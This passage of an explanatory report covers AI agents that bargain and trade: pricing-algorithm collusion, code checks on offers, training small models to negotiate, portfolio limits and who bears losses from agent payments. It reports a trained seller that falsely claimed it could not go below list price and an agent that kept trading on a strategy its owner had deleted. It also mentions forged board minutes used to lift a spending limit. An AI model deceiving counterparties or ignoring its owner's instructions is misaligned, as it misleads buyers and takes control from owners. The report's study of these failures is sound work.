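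Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns ordinary pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations with one local competitor, which found that profit margins rose after both stations adopted such software, but not when only one did. Most of this research covers markets with two firms, and theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more firms.

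Buying agents that accept the first proposal could make collusion easier, because a shop gains less from cutting its price if customers don't compare prices. If the shop that undercuts its rival earned $60 instead of $80, it would gain only $10 before prices fell. Keeping the price high would then be worthwhile at any discount factor above one third. *Who Leads and Who Collects* and *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* both use a formula for customers' demand, so their experiments can't show whether buying agents would have this effect.

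## Training, tools and limits that reduce the errors

Some errors in trading and bargaining are much easier to fix than others. A few lines of code can stop a buyer's agent from paying $105 for a bicycle when its limit is $100, but they can't show that the seller would have taken $60. Getting a better price requires training or better information, and neither helps if the owner set the wrong limit.

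### Checking an offer before it goes out

Because the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues separates binding offers from conversation, a program could enforce a price limit there by checking only the commands that make or accept an offer. For a buyer with a maximum of *b* and a seller with a minimum of *s*, the conditions are

buyer: price + all fees ≤ *b*

seller: price − all costs the seller pays ≥ *s*

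Such a program can catch the delivery-fee mistake, in which a buyer's agent with a $100 limit tries to accept the bicycle for $75 plus $30 for delivery.

1. The program holds the acceptance before the seller sees it.
2. It looks up the seller's offer in its own records, because the model's summary may leave out the delivery fee.
3. It adds 75 and 30 to get 105.
4. Because 105 is more than 100, it blocks the acceptance and tells the model why.
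5. The model offers $65 plus $30 for delivery. The total is $95, so the program sends the offer.

Bergemann and colleagues' simulator recorded irrational deals instead of blocking them. A check that rejected such deals would have stopped all 23 of GPT-4.1's loss-making sales to o3. In Liu and colleagues' multi-buyer market, the software discards any bid above the buyer's budget and makes the model try again.

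The check depends on the numbers it uses, so a program that ignored the risk of unsold stock would approve the same bad deals that retailers accepted in the supply-chain negotiations. The check would also approve a price of $99, which leaves the buyer a gain of only $1. An agent that makes many purchases also needs a limit on its total spending. That limit has to be stored where nothing in the conversation can change it. Otherwise, someone could use forged board minutes to remove it, as happened at *The Wall Street Journal*'s shop.

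### Rules for messages between agents

Albayaydh and Zhao propose a program that sits between two agents and checks each message before delivering it. For bargaining, its rules include a set order of turns, a fixed deadline, and a ban on shares that add up to more than the whole. The program returns any message that breaks a rule to the sender. It delivers suspicious messages but flags them, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one.

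None of the listed rules compares a price with a reservation price. A program between the two parties would have to know their secret limits to do this, so each agent should run the check itself.

In the main test, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the reverse values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good creates a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly creates 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum achieved in negotiations that ended in agreement. Each condition had 30 negotiations.

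| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed message format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

Every negotiation with a fixed format ended in agreement, but Llama 3.1 8B still did little better than an even split. The checks made results more consistent, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, whose standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 points. They barely changed the average, because a message that follows every rule can still fail to propose a good trade.

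A second test used a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what they pay, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid matched its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Against a rival who bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss of 5. The right bidder still won every time, so checking only who won would not have revealed the problem.

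The researchers also had three agents divide five tasks, but only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to their own code, which gave agents the same instructions in every condition. There is no useful evidence yet that the framework works in three-party negotiations or with any frontier model.

### Training a model to bargain

A price check can't turn an acceptable deal into a good one. Bergemann and colleagues tried to improve the bargaining itself by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 from transcripts of it bargaining with itself. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The models bargained with GPT-4.1 eight times in each situation, and training compared each attempt with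 the average of the eight. The reward was

0.5 × (valid commands + commands that ran + consistency) + surplus share

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. An agent lost consistency points if, for example, it accepted a deal worse than one it had already rejected. The table shows some of the results against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which neither stage of training included.

| Measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
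|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's irrational deals, no bargaining zone | GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| | o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

Imitation raised the 8B buyer's average share of the surplus against GPT-4.1 from 12% to 28%, with failed negotiations counted as 0. The gains carried over to o3-mini and were largest on the cheapest items, where the buyer's share rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

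After imitation training, the 14B seller got better prices but lost about half of its deals, so its average take against GPT-4.1 fell from 38% to at most 34%.

Reinforcement learning reversed most of these changes. The 14B seller recovered and took about 40% of the surplus on average. But the 8B buyer lost its gains. It took 20.4% of the surplus when it reached a deal, so its average across all negotiations could be no higher than that. After both stages, most measures were within about 2 percentage points of their starting values.

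The reward also failed to discourage irrational deals. If a seller who needs $60 for the bicycle accepts $55, the surplus part of the reward is 0, the same as if the seller had walked away. The 8B seller began making irrational deals again after reinforcement learning, though the 14B seller's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for these deals.

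### Training a seller to find the right buyer

Liu and colleagues' multi-buyer study of July 2026 used such a penalty. The researchers trained a Qwen3-30B seller with this reward:

- **−1** for offering or accepting a price below cost, or for breaking the format rules.
- **0** for ending without a deal.
- **(price − cost) / (list price − cost)** for a deal, up to a maximum of 1.

The training took 72 updates and used 802 products. Sales and offers below cost fell first, from about 25% of games to 0.5% within 12 updates. From then until about update 30, the seller mainly learned to close more deals, still at prices near cost. After that, it learned to test several buyers and hold out for the richest.

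In one game after training, the item cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The seller falsely told two buyers that it could not go below the list price, then sold to the richest buyer for $32.50. Its reward was (32.50 − 18.75)/(34.99 − 18.75), or 0.85. The reward included no penalty for lying.

Liu and colleagues tested the seller on 128 new products, first with three buyers like those in training and then in the five-buyer market, where budgets varied more.

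| | Trained Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.1, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three buyers: average reward | 0.580 | 0.123 |
| Three buyers: deal rate | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| Three buyers: gap between cost and list price captured, in deals | 70.0% | 18.1% |
| Five buyers: average reward | 0.540 | 0.400 |
| Five buyers: deal rate | 70.7% | 95.1% |
| Five buyers: gap captured, in deals | 77.0% | 42.1% |

Before training, the same Qwen model scored −0.151 with three buyers. The improvement is large, and much of it remained in the second market. But every buyer in both tests was a version of that Qwen model, trained to buy, so the results show that the skill transfers to new products, budgets and opening offers, but not that it would work on people or other companies' models.

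### Creating value or taking it

The buyer in the $32.50 sale would have paid up to $38.37. The sale created a surplus of $38.37 − $18.75 = $19.62, of which the seller got $13.75 and the buyer $5.87. The second-richest buyer would have paid at most $25.83, so a sale to that buyer would have created only $7.08. Finding the richest buyer therefore created value, while charging that buyer $32.50 instead of, say, $25 only moved $7.50 from the buyer to the seller.

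Hard bargaining can also destroy value. With five buyers, the trained seller made far fewer deals than GPT-5.1. Its deals would have to create about 35% more surplus on average to match GPT-5.1's total (95.1/70.7 = 1.35). It did sell to the richest buyer in 70.7% of its deals, compared with 46.5% for GPT-5.1, but the study doesn't report the buyers' gains, so it's unclear which seller created more total surplus.

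In a clearer case, about half of the 14B seller's negotiations failed after imitation training even though a profitable deal existed, and both sides lost. If buyers and sellers all used agents trained to hold out, their price advantages would tend to cancel out, but the missed deals would remain.

### Limits on a portfolio

Owners of trading agents can also set limits, and models have been better at following these than at picking stocks. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage $1 million in large US stocks. The system turns an instruction such as "balanced" into numerical limits, here at most 10% of the portfolio in one stock and at most 20 stocks. After the model proposes a portfolio, an ordinary program trims anything that exceeds a limit.

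Five models made 90 proposals under the balanced limits, and all 90 followed both rules before the program changed anything. But the program also restricts positions in stocks that are hard to trade in large amounts, and the models had no direct access to those restrictions. It trimmed 37 of the 90 proposals to meet them, 33 of which came from Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini. Automatic checks are therefore useful even for models that follow instructions well.

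The program will enforce a misunderstood instruction as strictly as a correctly understood one. When an owner describes a goal in their own words, a language model translates it into limits. If the translation is too uncertain, the system uses the "balanced" limits instead. A cautious investor whose request is unclear could therefore get a limit of 10% per stock rather than the "conservative" limit of 5%.

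Wang tested limits written in the prompt. One rule required GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the prompt described the market as uncertain or risky. The rule cut the share of its money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs (two for each of the three market periods). The portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. Returns were 5.6 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −19.4 to 4.5, so the effect on profit is unclear.

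Always holding at least 30% in cash had a similar effect. It raised returns by 11.9 points in the falling market of 2022 but lowered them by 21.4 points in 2020, when prices recovered. No rule improved the choice of stocks. A set of four risk rules seemed to raise returns by 7.3 points in an earlier trial with three models, but returns were 7.5 points lower when Wang repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither result was statistically significant.

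Wang concludes that builders should supply the trading signal themselves and use the model to act on it. OpenPM's results fit this advice. When GPT-5 analysed the stocks, four of the five models built portfolios that beat an equal split among the top-rated stocks, by 1.1 to 5.3 points, but none did when DeepSeek-V3.2 did the analysis. Those portfolios all began on the same day, however, so the difference could be specific to that period.

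One model obeyed a simple cash rule, but that doesn't show that agents follow rules dependably. In DX Research Group's second fleet, an agent kept trading on a strategy its owner had deleted. Important limits should be enforced in code as well as stated in the prompt.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

When an unwanted payment does go through, the law determines who bears the loss. The binding rules mostly predate AI agents, and much of what regulators have published about agents is advice or plans.

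According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, a business that uses an agent to deal with customers is responsible for it as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business should test the agent and have a person check its decisions regularly, though the guidance doesn't call for human approval of every transaction. A service that uses an agent to find deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, which would help customers whose agent tends to take the first offer.

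The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the consumer law behind it is. A business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Businesses must not mislead customers, so an agent that falsely claims it can't go below the list price could create a legal problem for its owner. The guidance doesn't cover agents that shoppers use themselves.

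When an agent pays on a shopper's behalf, the main question is whether the shopper authorised the payment. UK payment firms must refund unauthorised transactions unless they can prove gross negligence or deliberate deception by the customer, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this rule was "designed around human behaviour". The rule doesn't settle what happens when a shopper allows $100 and the agent spends $105.

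Freshfields (2026), another law firm, found no guidance on that question in May 2026. It suggests regulators might copy the binding UK rule for people tricked by fraudsters into sending money. Under that rule, the customer's payment firm usually refunds the loss, up to £85,000, and splits the cost with the recipient's firm. The rule covers fraud, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that misread a price.

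These rules may change. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new ones on consent and liability, because the current identity checks assume that a person starts each payment. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the UK government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agents.

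PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), planned a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The following month, the FCA published guidance on financial agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments. Firms that offer these agents may be legally required to get FCA authorisation.

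In the United States, the owner may have to bear the loss. Under Regulation E, a binding rule on electronic payments, a payment isn't unauthorised if the customer gave someone access to the account and that person exceeded the customer's instructions. *Regulation and Compliance*, an online summary of payment rules, argues that this already applies to AI agents. But the official interpretation it quotes refers to a "person", so whether the rule covers software is open to dispute.

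Even with a clear rule, a bank would need to know what the shopper had authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If the shopper's software sent the bank a secure record of a $100 limit, the bank could refuse a $105 payment even if the agent's own check had failed.
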